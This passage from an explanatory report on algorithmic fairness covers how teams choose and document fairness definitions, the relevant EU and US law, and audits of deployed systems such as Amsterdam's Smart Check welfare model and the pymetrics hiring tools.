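In the first row the base rates are equal, so no theorem prevents a rule from meeting all the definitions, but the current rule still doesn't meet them. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) gives a similar example of an insurer that checks claims for fraud. A third of men's claims and a third of women's are fraudulent, but the classifier catches 50% of the men's fraudulent claims and 29% of the women's. The insurer can try to fix this fault in the classifier without giving up any definition of fairness.

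The COMPAS figures are hard to interpret because re-arrest is an imperfect record of reoffending. US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in the statistics Chouldechova cited, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended. Suppose 60% of both groups reoffended, and police caught 86% of the black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones. The records would then show about the same base rates as the COMPAS data, 51% and 39%. No evidence supports these supposed figures, but the example shows that the recorded gap could come entirely from policing. In that case the published error rates would also be wrong, because some of the people counted as false positives had reoffended.

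Errors in the data change the conflict only if they affect the groups differently. ProPublica's mistake with dates raised the base rate for defendants as a whole. If it multiplied the odds of re-arrest by the same factor in both groups, the ratio between their odds stays at 1.63, and its effect on the error rates doesn't change.

If the gap is real, someone has to decide which inequality is more acceptable, and that choice can't be derived mathematically. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests starting from how the system will be used. For a screening test that leads to a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. For detention, it favours equal false positive rates, because a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to everyone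 needs a calibrated score. These suggestions resemble the earlier rule of thumb about punishment and help, and are similarly hard to apply to decisions that both punish and help.

The theorems also treat base rates as fixed, although a decision-maker can sometimes change them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* describes a model by Jung and colleagues in which people decide whether to obey the law partly in response to how a court classifies them. If the evidence about people is equally informative in each group, the rule that minimizes crime also gives the groups equal error rates. The employer could similarly pay for training in B before people apply. Each additional qualified applicant from B would narrow the gap in base rates and so reduce the conflict between the definitions.

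## Choosing and documenting a definition in a project

After a team has looked for the source of bias and tested candidate definitions, it still has to choose a definition. Several published guides turn this choice into a series of questions. Ruf and Detyniecki, who work for the insurer AXA, built one called the Fairness Compass. The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) uses a "fairness tree" from the Aequitas audit toolkit. *Machine learning fairness notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020) turns 13 criteria into a decision diagram.

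The table lists the questions in order. The last column shows the path through the diagram that ends at predictive parity. "Precision" is another name for the positive predictive value, and "recall" for the true positive rate.

| Step | Fairness Compass | Amsterdam's fairness tree | Makhlouf and colleagues' diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does a law or policy require equal representation? | Does fairness here concern selection rates or errors? | Is the complaint about unequal results, or about use of the protected attribute? |
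| 2 | If so, equal numbers or equal shares? | For selection rates, equal numbers or equal shares? | Is deliberate manipulation, discrimination against combinations of traits, or representation bias likely? |
| 3 | Should the definition reflect differences in base rates? | For errors, do you trust the labels? | Does a regulation or standard apply? |
| 4 | Is the true outcome available? | Does the decision punish or help? | Are the labels reliable, and are historical and measurement bias unlikely? |
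| 5 | Does a legitimate factor explain the gap? | If it helps, can you reach most people in need, or only a few? | Does precision or recall matter more? |
| 6 | Are the labels biased? | Whose errors matter most? | Is the threshold fixed? |
| 7 | Does precision or recall matter more? | | Do false positives or false negatives matter more? |
| 8 | Is the output a score or a yes-or-no decision? | | |
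| 9 | Which errors matter more? | | |

The Compass addresses the source of bias in two places. Its question about base rates distinguishes real differences between groups, such as 99% of breast cancers occurring in women, from differences that come from data collection or past discrimination. If the team decides to treat the groups as equal, it can use only definitions that ignore the outcome, such as demographic parity. If the labels are biased, the Compass suggests trying to correct them first and using the same definitions if that fails.

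Of these questions, Amsterdam's decision tree includes only the one about trusting the labels, and a team reaches it only after deciding that errors matter more than selection rates. If the team doesn't trust the labels, the tree leads to counterfactual fairness. The handbook says people can generally trust the labels in most datasets, which seems optimistic for labels that record human judgments.

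Makhlouf and colleagues recommend definitions according to the source of bias a team suspects, using the six sources in the earlier version of Suresh and Guttag's list. For historical or measurement bias they recommend demographic parity, although only measurement bias puts an error in the records that demographic parity might undo. For representation bias they recommend individual fairness, provided the measurements are sound. For aggregation, evaluation or deployment bias they recommend definitions that rely on a causal model.

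They also write that people can usually judge their criteria without expertise in the field concerned. Yet they say that finding the source of bias requires a deep understanding of the application, and that teams typically find it only by analysing the results afterwards. The employer's case fits the second statement better.

None of the three guides covers the case where qualified people in one group are missing from the data. Representation bias is the closest match, but it concerns groups with too few records, and the employer has 1,000 records from group B.

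### One hiring case, two guides

Suppose the employer from the running example has no diversity quota and suspects that its assessors underrated people in B. The employer answers "no" to the Compass's question about policy, then decides that the recorded base rates of 50% and 30% reflect the assessors rather than the applicants. These answers lead to demographic parity.

The first question in Amsterdam's decision tree is whether the employer cares about selection rates or errors, and either answer would be reasonable. Choosing selection rates leads to demographic parity. If the employer chooses errors and then says it doesn't trust the labels, the tree leads to counterfactual fairness, which requires a causal model. The handbook's text differs from its tree by recommending demographic parity for a company that has hired almost no women as software engineers.

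The table repeats the exercise for the other explanations of the employer's records.

| What the employer believes | Fairness Compass | Amsterdam's tree | Match from the earlier sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors underrated people in B | Demographic parity | Demographic parity or counterfactual fairness | Demographic parity, or equal opportunity if all errors go one way and don't depend on features |
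| Qualified people in B did not apply | Demographic parity | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
| The records are right, and B's schools were worse | Demographic parity to make up for the schools, otherwise equal opportunity | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | No match, because the choice is moral |

The second row is the most worrying. The Compass treats missing people and wrong labels alike, as problems of data collection. But the earlier test showed that enforcing demographic parity makes a fair classifier worse when qualified people have stayed away. Amsterdam's tree can lead to equal opportunity, which is half of the right answer, but only if the employer says it cares about errors.

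Different answers to a question in a decision tree can lead to equivalent fairness definitions. In Amsterdam's tree, an organization that can help only a few of the people in need should compare recall across groups, while one that can help most of them, and cares most about people in need, should compare false negative rates. Recall is one minus the false negative rate, so if either is equal across groups, the other is too. When they aren't equal, the gap between groups can still look very different in an audit that reports ratios. Recall of 90% and 80% gives a ratio of 0.89, while the matching false negative rates of 10% and 20% differ by a factor of two.

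Other questions lead a team to choose a definition it can measure. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend predictive parity for lending because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. That reason is practical, but it doesn't make predictive parity fair, since a decision-maker can satisfy the definition while turning away most of the qualified people in one group.

Makhlouf and colleagues warn that their diagram can mislead anyone who follows it mechanically. The guides are probably most useful for exposing assumptions. The online version of the Compass lets a team record its reason for each answer, so anyone who disagrees with the result can find the answer that led to it.

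### What people affected by decisions choose

Developers usually make these choices, but the people affected may want something else. For *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026) recruited 30 people without AI expertise and asked them to judge a model that rated applicants' credit as good or bad. In sessions of nearly two hours, each participant chose which features the model should not discriminate on, picked a fairness definition for each, and set the largest deviation from perfect fairness they would accept. Four participants cared only about which inputs the model should use to assess whether someone could afford a loan. The researchers analysed the choices of the other 26, who cared about the model's results.

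These participants chose about six features each. Gender, foreign-worker status and age were the most popular, but 15 people also chose the feature recording whether an applicant had a registered telephone. Participants paired a feature with a definition 128 times in total. Six participants used one approach throughout, and the other 20 used between two and four.

| Definition | Times chosen |
|---|---|
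| Counterfactual fairness | 31 |
| A definition of the participant's own | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | 20 |
| Conditional demographic parity | 18 |
| Consistency (similar people get similar results) | 18 |
| Equalized odds | 10 |
| Demographic parity | 0 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that lay people want something more nuanced than experts usually provide. The figures support this, but the participants' choice of "counterfactual fairness" in the first row is not evidence that they wanted a causal model. In the study, the term meant that a person's result stays the same when one feature changes and all the others stay fixed. Verma and Rubin applied this test to sex, and a developer can pass it by deleting the feature. Many of the participants who chose it thought that the feature was irrelevant to repaying a loan.

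Participants' complete rejection of demographic parity is also hard to interpret. Demographic parity is most useful when labels are wrong, but the tool described the recorded outcome as people's "real" credit, even though the researchers warned participants that the data might be biased. Two participants objected to grouping people by the recorded outcome and considered it more objective to compare people with similar features.

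Participants also set stricter tolerances than experts, who commonly allow 10% or 20%. The participants' average was 6% for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2% for equalized odds on foreign-worker status. A team could not check the 3.2% tolerance on the study's data, because only 37 of the 1,000 people in the full dataset are in the smaller foreign-worker category. A test set of 200 would contain about seven of them, so changing one decision would move that group's selection rate by about 14 percentage points.

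Most participants were young and had a university degree, and the study covered one scenario, so a bank can't choose a definition from the results alone. The results suggest that a bank should ask its customers, and that it may need different definitions for different features.

### What practitioners do

According to the research that Luo and colleagues review, experts often check only one protected attribute or apply the same definition to several. Some reuse the definition their organization used last time. Nearly half of the studies that try to reduce unfairness rely on a single measure.

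Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people who build AI systems, with experience across 23 countries. Ten said their organizations had no official documentation of fairness requirements, and one of them said everything happened in internal meetings. Eleven kept some record on shared platforms such as Jira or Confluence. Only one described using fairness metrics to work out what the requirements should be.

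More often, practitioners began with the data. Fourteen described handling fairness by steps such as cleaning or balancing data or adjusting the model. These steps can help, but a team that balances its data before asking why they are unbalanced has already assumed a cause. Practitioners also tended to put accuracy, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness. The counts cover only what came up in interviews with a small and varied sample, so they don't measure how common each habit is.

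The paper also contains a mistake that shows why a record should include formulas. It describes demographic parity and statistical parity as two definitions that a system can rarely satisfy at the same time, but they are two names for the same definition.

*How Fair Are We?* (d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues, 2024) describes a better division of labour, in which experts in the field and lawyers define the bias, a data scientist proposes a metric that fits, and all of them judge the results. Most of the software tools it reviewed didn't let users add their own definition of fairness. A team that starts by choosing from a tool's built-in definitions may therefore never work out with experts and lawyers what bias it needs to address.

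The City of Amsterdam recommends including a representative sample of the people whom the model may affect. It also suggests showing everyone simulated results with different errors for different groups, because people find it easier to react to those than to formulas. (The next section describes how the city's own welfare model turned out.)

### Meeting a definition without serving its purpose

Even a well-chosen definition may not achieve what the team wanted. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights asked Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, how well fairness methods match the legal idea of discrimination. Interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Weerts criticized developers who optimize a model and simply add a constraint, such as selecting equal numbers of men and women. "But there are a billion ways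 to achieve that," Weerts said, and many have little to do with the reason for wanting equality.

The employer's case supports this. Suppose the earlier explanation is right, and the labels are biased but the base rates are equal, so that 450 people in each group are really qualified. The current rule rejects 60 of the qualified people in A and 90 in B. The employer wants demographic parity because it thinks its assessors have overlooked people in B. It could achieve parity in at least three ways.

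| Method | Selection rate in both groups | Qualified people rejected, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Reject 120 certificate holders from A at random | 38% | About 154 and 90 |
| Select 120 more people from B at random | 50% | 60 and about 73 |
| Have new, unbiased assessors re-examine everyone, and select the qualified | 45% | 0 and 0 |

All three methods would pass the same audit. The first does nothing for the people the assessors overlooked, and the second reaches only about 17 of them. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a deliberate version of the second, which they call masking. A prejudiced employer selects carefully from one group and at random from the other, and can then point to equal selection rates.

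The best reply to Weerts is that a team can write its purpose into the requirements. If the employer must also report how many qualified people it rejects in each group, estimated by re-examining a sample, the first two methods no longer look like successes. As another safeguard, Makhlouf and colleagues suggest using individual fairness wherever masking is likely. That would detect an employer that selects at random, but it needs a good measure of similarity. They also advise against individual fairness when measurements are biased, so their diagram is of little help to an employer that suspects both problems.

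This reply answers only part of the objection. Weerts also points out that fairness methods can't show whether a difference between groups is justified, which population to compare against, or what the consequences are for the people who lose out. The employer needs outside evidence and judgment for each of these. Re-examining 2,000 people is also expensive, and Weerts thinks organizations should count such costs. Money for fraud detection, for instance, might be better spent on preventing fraud. Still, Weerts thinks algorithms can be acceptable in some cases if organizations build them properly.

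The Institute advises organizations to analyse their systems with a team that includes at least a legal expert, an expert in the field and a data scientist. Nearly thirty Dutch organizations, with Weerts's involvement, have also written a non-binding guideline on profiling algorithms.

### What European law asks for

The law does little to narrow the choice of definition. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for possible biases in their data and take steps to prevent and reduce them, but it doesn't name a fairness definition. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* that laws requiring checks for bias give little guidance on how to judge the evidence.

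The employer's screening tool would count as high-risk because Annex III of the Act includes recruitment, but the EU has postponed the rules for such systems. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are products, or parts of products, under existing EU product law, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

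One reason for the delay was to give companies access to technical standards before the rules apply, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The European standards bodies are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283. Companies often prefer to follow a standard because it turns a general duty into specific steps.

The Omnibus also made it easier to check for bias. Most group definitions require data on ethnicity, health or other sensitive traits, which EU privacy law restricts. AKOS reports that a new Article 4a allows organizations to process such data to address bias if this is strictly necessary and anonymized or synthetic data would not be enough. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes this as an extension of the existing legal basis. An employer that records why it needed sensitive data can more easily show that it met these conditions.

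### What US law asks for

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment, where a decision uses a protected attribute, from disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group. Makhlouf and colleagues recommend causal definitions for disparate treatment claims, because the plaintiff has to show that the attribute influenced the decision. Comparing results across groups may be enough for disparate impact claims.

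The four-fifths rule belongs to the second kind. The federal guidelines call it a rule of thumb, but two of the guides overstate it. Amsterdam's handbook says a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's amounts to discrimination, and Makhlouf and colleagues say a difference of more than 20% is illegal.

The record should also state exactly which figures the team compares, because the choice can change the result. The employer's gap of 12 percentage points is well under 20, but the ratio of its selection rates is 0.76, which is below 0.8. The ratio of its rejection rates, 50% and 62%, is 0.81.

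New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific about procedure. As Jafta and colleagues summarize it, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and give the required notices. The city's rules require auditors to compare selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity but set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.76 and still comply.

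In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so employees can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Civil Rights Act.

Since 1991 the same Act has barred employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, which limits how they can close a gap. Many of the corrections described in earlier sections amount to a separate threshold for each group, so a US employer may be unable to use them even if they would make its decisions more accurate. Re-examining everyone with better assessors avoids this problem.

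The legal scholar Edwin Eboigbe links each of three sources of bias to a different legal theory, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026).

| Source | Legal theory | How it might arise for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Code: someone wrote a discriminatory rule | Disparate treatment | A programmer deducts points from everyone in B |
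| Data: the system learned a pattern from skewed records | Disparate impact | The classifier learns from the assessors' ratings |
| Design: nobody tested a choice, such as which features to use | A duty to investigate, which courts have not yet fully developed | The employer relies on the trade certificate without checking whether it means the same in both groups |

Eboigbe warns that a good defence in one category can be useless or even harmful in another. For example, an employer accused of writing a discriminatory rule might reply that it never looked at how the tool treats different groups. If the employer had a duty to investigate, that reply would come close to admitting that it breached the duty.

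The proposal gives teams a legal reason to find the source of bias, but its categories are too broad for choosing a fairness definition. Wrong labels, missing applicants and accurate records of unequal schooling would probably all count as "data", although each needs a different response.

### Setting a tolerance

A fairness definition needs a tolerance to be usable, because even a fair system will show some gap by chance, especially in small groups. Suppose a classifier's true selection rate is 80% for qualified people in both group A and group B. With 50 qualified people in A and 30 in B, the measured gap will exceed 10 percentage points roughly one time in four. A tolerance that suits a large employer could therefore wrongly flag many small ones.

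Jafta and colleagues found a related problem with decisions about people in different places, such as loans across a city. Results can cluster by neighbourhood for legitimate reasons, such as the local job market, and these clusters may overlap by chance with where a protected group lives. The researchers simulated cities and tested an audit designed to wrongly flag about 5% of fair systems. It wrongly flagged up to 21% when they used a threshold from another population, but between 3.4% and 6.2% when they calibrated the threshold on each city's own population.

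The improvement also reduced the audit's chance of detecting an unfair system from 27.4% to 22.4%. Because such an audit misses more than three quarters of unfair systems, passing it is weak evidence of fairness.

Jafta and colleagues also recommend deciding who counts as comparable, and which differences are legitimate, before anyone sees the outcomes. Otherwise an auditor could adjust these decisions until the system passes. The tolerance needs to be set in advance for the same reason. The employer already knows that its selection rates differ by 12 percentage points, so choosing a tolerance of 15 now would not be convincing.

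### A one-page record

A team can record its main decisions and the reasons for them in a short document. It should also record what would make it reconsider, because the cause of a bias can change while the system stays the same. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an admissions system at St George's Hospital Medical School, built on the decisions of staff who had rejected applications with spelling and grammar mistakes. The system came to associate race, birthplace and address with rejection, and continued to do so after the English of non-native applicants had improved.

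The record below is for the employer, and assumes that it has re-examined some applicants and found label bias.

| Entry | The employer's record |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Stop rejecting qualified people from B because earlier assessors underrated them. |
| Suspected source | Label bias. Assessors failed qualified people in B and passed unqualified people in A. |
| Evidence | New assessors, who didn't know the applicants' group or earlier rating, re-examined 100 people from each group with each label. In B, 20 of the 100 recorded as unqualified were qualified (95% interval: 13 to 29). In A, 10 of the 100 recorded as qualified were not. The other two samples contained no errors. Outside figures suggest that qualified people were equally likely to apply in both groups. |
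| Definition chosen | Demographic parity: P(D = 1 given A) = P(D = 1 given B), among all applicants. It doesn't use the faulty labels, and the corrected base rates are nearly equal, at 45% and 44%. The employer will also report how many qualified people it rejects in each group, so that random selection can't pass as success. |
| Definitions given up | Equalized odds and predictive parity as requirements. The original labels can't test them reliably, so the employer will only estimate them from re-examined cases. |
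| Tolerance | A gap of 5 percentage points in selection rates, set before testing the new system. With 1,000 applicants per group, about one fair system in 40 would exceed it by chance. Recalculate if the number of applicants changes. |
| What would reopen the choice | Evidence that qualified people in B are not applying; corrected base rates that differ by more than chance would explain; assessors' errors that depend on features such as the certificate; new assessors, a new job description or a change in the law. |

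## Checking the choice in deployed systems

A fairness definition that suits the suspected source of bias can still fail in use, either because the suspicion was wrong or because the people and the decisions have changed since the definition was chosen. Researchers and journalists have examined a few deployed systems in enough detail to show how this happens.

### A health score with the wrong target

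US hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Such tools cover about 200 million people in the US each year, according to industry estimates cited in *Augmentation or erosion*. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of these products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. The software used the cost of a patient's care as its label for how ill the patient was. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software gave Black patients lower scores.

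The scores looked fair by one common check. They were calibrated to the recorded label, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. An invented example shows how a program can pass this check and still be unfair. Suppose each chronic illness adds $2,000 to a patient's yearly cost in group A, but only $1,500 in group B, whose members have more trouble getting appointments. A program predicts these costs perfectly and offers help to everyone at $6,000 or more. Patients in A then qualify with three illnesses, while patients in B need four. The program still meets calibration, equalized odds and predictive parity, because all three compare its predictions with actual costs, and the two always match.

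Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also reports. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated the 46.5% figure in a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it. The figure therefore measures the size of the disparity, and a retrained model might not remove all of it.

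Using cost as the prediction target is label bias, according to *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*. Demographic parity can correct label bias if the groups have equal base rates, but these groups did not. Black patients were about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so their selection rate was already about one and a half times that of white patients. Enforcing demographic parity would have given them fewer places. The better response was to replace the label. The checklist includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs, which could have prompted this change before launch.

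### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The City of Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so the city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share that found a real problem. The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which analysed the model and group-level results that the city supplied. The model used 15 features, none of them gender or nationality, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56.

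Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Label bias was the obvious concern, since caseworkers might have wrongly labelled more non-Dutch people as worth investigating. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

Being flagged is the "positive" decision here, and nobody wants it. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

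| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Everyone flagged ÷ everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city chose to equalize the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This measure is also easy to monitor, since the city needs only the size of each group and what investigators found when they followed up flags.

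The weakness of the false positive share is that it depends on base rates. The figures in the table imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were worth investigating. If the city had equalized the false positive shares at 13.7%, the false positive rates would have been 26% and 34%. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the non-Dutch ones would still have been almost a third more likely to face an investigation. The two measures would differ less if few applications in either group had problems, because almost everyone would then count as not worth investigating.

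### The reweighting and the pilot

The city first tested the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among applicants labelled as worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones, and it did the reverse among the other applicants. In effect, this treats the recorded gap between the groups as an error. The city then piloted the new model on live applications in 2023. The table shows which group was more likely to be wrongly flagged.

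| | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, without the model | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, first test | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, first test | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The first row does not fit the label bias explanation well, because the caseworkers' errors disadvantaged Dutch applicants. Selection bias could explain both this and the original model's behaviour. The training data covered only people whom the city had investigated. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigation on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would have found nothing, and the model would have learned to associate features common among Dutch applicants with low risk. This is a guess, but the city could have tested it by investigating a random sample of applications. The reweighting removed a gap in the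 results but did not show what had caused it.

It also substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates and the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports.

Several explanations for the pilot's results are possible, and they don't all explain the same thing.

More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. If 7% is also the true share, and over-representing these cases was the only flaw in the training data, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real chance of only about 9%. The over-representation would explain why the model flagged too many people, and the city could have fixed that with a higher threshold. It doesn't explain the change of direction, because over-representation raises everyone's odds by the same factor.

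The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, too few to reliably detect some differences in error rates between groups. Suppose half the applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. If both rates were doubled, it would be about one time in thirty. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 10% and 12.2%, the city would have needed about 6,400 applications.

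Drift could help explain the reversal by sex. More than a year separated the two sets of applications, so the applicants may have changed. The people judging the flagged cases may also have changed their standards, which matters when a label is open to interpretation. Overcorrection seems a weaker explanation, because the reweighted model still wrongly flagged more men when the city ran it on the earlier applications.

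The city's own evaluation reached a similar conclusion, finding the bias analysis inconclusive, according to openresearch.amsterdam, which hosts the city's research. The same page reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased and that detection of problem cases hardly improved. The Lighthouse Reports account seems better supported because the newsroom published the group-level counts, although the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results when it ran the newsroom's tests.

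### The decision to stop

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. No sample can provide that certainty, so the condition would have been hard for any system to meet. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. At the pilot's pace, that would have added between 3,800 and 6,400 applications, which might have been enough to determine whether the gap was real.

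Others thought the project should never have reached a pilot. In March 2022, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had advised the city to stop, arguing that the intrusion was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, objected that reweighting by nationality could leave groups such as migrant women worse off without anyone noticing. More testing would not have fully resolved either objection.

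After stopping the project, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The debate partly overlooked this drawback. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, told the reporters that going back to caseworkers was also a decision.

Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's official entry for Smart Check, marks the model as out of use but does not reflect the pilot's results. It still lists as an advantage that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, a finding from before the pilot.

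### Bias from handwritten rules and accurate records

Bias can enter a system that has no training labels. Dutch students who live away from their parents receive a larger grant, and the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose whom to check for false claims. Officials wrote the profile's rules themselves, rating students as riskier if they were younger, attended vocational education or lived close to their parents. None of these features records ethnicity, but the profile led DUO to check students with a migration background more often. The Dutch government apologized in 2024.

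Friedman and Nissenbaum would call this pre-existing bias, because it came from the designers' assumptions. Comparing selection rates can reveal it. Error rates would be much harder to compare, since DUO didn't know how many of the students it never checked were cheating. Conditioning on type of education, to allow for real differences in risk, may hide the effect of the rule being examined.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) describes a model that Austria's public employment service developed to sort unemployed people into three tiers by their chances of finding work, using gender and care obligations among other variables. Being a woman lowered the predicted chance. If employers do hire fewer women, such a score can be accurate and calibrated while reflecting historical bias. The service planned to concentrate its support on the middle tier, so a lower score could help a woman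 who dropped from the top tier to the middle and harm one who dropped from the middle to the bottom. Equal error rates would not show whether the support went to the right people.

### Five years of decisions at an employment agency

Galdón-Clavell's audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, covers about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022. An analyst at the agency turns each vacancy into search terms, runs them on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and uses the results to draw up a shortlist for the employer.

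From registration to hiring, the process looks fair to women, who made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired. The hiring figure may be unreliable because the agency doesn't systematically collect results after it sends out a shortlist. At the shortlisting stage, the gap between women and men depends on the job.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
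| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |

In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted. People aged 55 and over were absent from every stage, although they make up 15.6% of the local workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

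The gap in shortlisting also narrowed, from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Part of this came from the fall in overall shortlisting rates from about 18% to 9%, because halving both groups' rates would also halve the gap, to a little over 3 points. The rest reflects a real change in women's relative chances, though a different mix of candidates or vacancies could have caused it. An audit in either year alone would have given a misleading picture of the other.

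The audit found where the gaps appear but could not identify their source. They could come from the candidates, from TalentClue's ranking or from the analysts' choices. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did so. The data also contain no qualifications or work experience, so the audit could compare selection rates but not the chances of equally qualified people. Choosing a fairness definition would be premature here, because some possible causes, such as analysts filtering out women, would only require the agency to stop the practice.

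Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies need continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits. Galdón-Clavell works at Eticas, an auditing firm with a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the changes between 2017 and 2022 support it.

### Hiring tools that pass in aggregate

In June 2026 the press reported that AI hiring tools can pass a bias audit and still disadvantage Black and Asian applicants for particular jobs. The reports were based on *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All the applicants played online games made by one company, pymetrics, whose models recommended some of them to the employer based on how they played.

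Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But US guidelines apply that rule to each job separately, so the researchers also calculated the ratio for every position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions at once.

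| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications sent to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |
| Extra recommendations if rates had matched the most-selected group's | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The correction makes a large difference. Without it, 17.6% of the positions would have counted as showing adverse impact on Black applicants. Some reports also confused the rows. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) gives 26% as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions, but 26% is the share of applications.

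An aggregate can hide these gaps, just as comparing A with B hid the treatment of women in the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering. New York City's guidance on its hiring law may encourage the mistake of relying on aggregates, since its example appears to pool a vendor's data from several employers before calculating the ratios.

The researchers don't know why the gaps arise, according to Stanford University (2026). The labels are one possible cause. For each job, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The models therefore learned to recognize people who play like an employer's existing staff, who may differ from other capable people for reasons unrelated to the work. The company also tries to remove adverse impact from each model before release, but the gaps may have arisen because live applicants differed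 from the people it tested the models on. The same problem may have affected Smart Check.

The study doesn't measure who would have done the job well, so it can't test equal opportunity. It also has no stated race for about 60% of applicants. Neither gap undermines the main result, that passing the four-fifths rule in aggregate is weak evidence that individual jobs pass it.

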